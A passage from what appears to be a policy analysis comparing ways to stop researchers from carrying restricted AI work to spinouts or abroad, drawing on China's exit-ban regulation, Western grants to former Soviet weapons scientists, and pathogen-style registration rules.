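A separate, published regulation took effect on 15 September. It lets ministries bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology-export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated in Sinocism, 2026). Officials must give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, point out that the authorities cannot use this power against someone merely because of their job or employer, but that the regulation sets no fixed length for a ban.

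China's internet regulator said the new rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said the activities covered "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). By 6 November, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no detailed rules for applying the technology provision and no reported use of it.

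Travel limits may keep know-how from American labs, but they would not help a public owner worried about leakage to a domestic spinout, since a DeepSeek researcher could still take it to a new company in Hangzhou. They could also backfire by pushing researchers to move abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites Bloomberg's view that ambitious researchers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Michigan's most productive inventors left when non-competes became enforceable there, and their passports were not at risk.

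This option restricts people's freedom the most. It also makes warnings less likely, because someone who needs official permission to attend a conference or take their children on holiday has a strong reason not to criticise the authorities or a favoured employer.

### Paying people to do safer work

In the 1990s, Western governments tried to make dangerous jobs less attractive to former Soviet weapons scientists, many of whom had lost their work and much of their income. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up a science centre in Moscow, and a second opened in Ukraine. From the mid-1990s the centres paid scientists to do peaceful research, such as developing cancer drugs or making nuclear reactors safer.

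Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By then the State Department had chosen 590 projects employing about 9,700 senior scientists. The main American budget for the centres had put $133.9 million into projects, or about $14,000 per senior scientist. That money also covered equipment and junior colleagues' pay.

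The centres reached only part of the group that worried their founders. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects, between 9 and 22 percent of the total, depending on the estimate. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on those projects that year, and auditors had no right to know what they did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry had never submitted a proposal.

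The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) judged the Moscow centre successful after two years, relying largely on meetings with officials, institute directors and scientists. Deborah Yarsike Ball presented better evidence in 2004, from a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12 percent of respondents with Western grants would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 percent of those without.

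Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the survey cannot show that grants caused the whole difference. The scientists who won grants may already have been more successful or had better contacts in the West, which would make a job in North Korea less tempting anyway. A separate figure for scientists who applied and failed would help, but the summary combines them with those who never applied. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because half the sample had received grants, so the two rates imply an average of 18.5 percent, but the summary gives 21 percent for all scientists.

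The survey has other weaknesses. The State Department programme it assessed also funded it, and the Russian atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes. People's answers about which jobs they would consider are also weak evidence of what they would do. Still, a gap of 13 percentage points is large, and it is the closest thing to a measured effect for any of the options here.

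A public owner could offer departing AI researchers a similar alternative by setting up a public institute with enough computing power for ambitious, supervised work. It would have to attract them with something other than pay. Five times the average wage meant a lot to a Russian physicist with no salary, but Birch's founders already had money and investors. They lacked permission and computers, which an institute could provide for experiments that the fund considered safe. It might appeal especially to safety researchers who would otherwise leave the field.

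Such a programme can easily pay the wrong people. GAO later examined a similar Energy Department programme and found that more than half of about 6,450 scientists in its sample claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. An AI institute could likewise fill up with researchers who would never have joined Birch, or train new people in the skills the owner wanted to contain. It would also need independent funding, since scientists who depended on the fund for grants might hesitate to criticise its decisions.

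### Making the rule apply to spinouts from the start

A law could cover Birch from its first day if it applied to what Birch did instead of how much it sold. American law already works this way for dangerous pathogens. Any laboratory that wants to hold Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria, whatever its size, must register with the federal government, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. A comparable AI law could apply to anyone who wanted to let AI systems run training experiments without human review. They would have to register first and follow the same delay as Alder.

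This would remove much of the reason to found Birch. It would also cover people who had changed jobs for ordinary reasons, and new graduates who had never worked at Alder. Researchers could still go wherever they wanted and criticise an employer as freely as before.

Enforcement would be difficult because Alder's experiments may look like ordinary software work, whereas an inspector can find a pathogen in a freezer. Cloud companies could help. The Cairo Review notes reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the government restricted the model. It suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators". A spinout without its own data centre would need a cloud account long before it had sales. But providers usually know how much computing a customer uses, not what the customer is testing, and closer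 inspection would expose the secrets of many harmless companies.

Alternatively, a new company could inherit a restriction from its founders. For example, any company that hired three or more people from a delayed project within a year, and did the same kind of work, might have to observe the delay until its original end date. The Sanders bill uses a similar idea of continuity to treat some foreign buyers as American because their shareholders are largely the same. A founder rule would be easier to enforce because the authorities would know who had resigned from Alder and where they had gone.

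The main objection to a founder rule is that it would act much like a non-compete, by making Alder's researchers a liability to anyone who hired them. Birch could also evade it by hiring two of them and having them teach everyone else. A fairer rule would base the restriction on the work and use the founders' histories only to decide which companies to inspect first.

Either kind of rule could burden small companies that pose no danger, and large labs might lobby for a broad definition to keep out competitors. A narrow definition would limit that harm, but would soon need updating as research methods changed. Neither rule would apply to a company that moved abroad unless other countries adopted it or Congress added a restriction on US persons.

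### How the options compare

The options differ in whether they act only on induced departures, which the safety rule causes, or also on background turnover.

| Option | Induced departures | Background turnover | Cost to liberty | Cost to warnings from staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pay and research freedom | Prevents some | Prevents some | None | Low, unless shares depend on silence |
| Paid leave for a few roles | Delays them | Delays it | Moderate | Low if staff may speak |
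| Restricted knowledge | Limits what people can use | Same | High | High |
| Limits on Americans' work | Stops Americans continuing the work abroad | Same | High | Low |
| Travel limits | Stops moves abroad only | Same | Very high | High |
| Grants for safer work | Redirects some | Redirects some | None | Low if funding is independent |
| Rules based on a company's work | Removes much of the reason to leave | Covers the work wherever it continues in the country | Moderate, mostly for companies | Low |

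In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, 78 moved to unconstrained developers each year, 18 of them because of the safety rule. If better terms kept nine of those 18, the other 69 researchers would still leave. A rule based on a company's work would cover the dangerous research of all 78 if they stayed in the country, so it could have the most effect relative to how much it restricts individual freedom. Its effect depends on whether inspectors can recognise such research, which nobody has yet shown for small automated experiments.

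A public owner also could not pass such a rule itself. It could use its votes and money to press for better terms and pay for a research institute, but the other options would need legislation. Birch took only four months to resume Alder's project. Congress rarely moves that fast, so a law first drafted after the researchers resigned would probably come too late.
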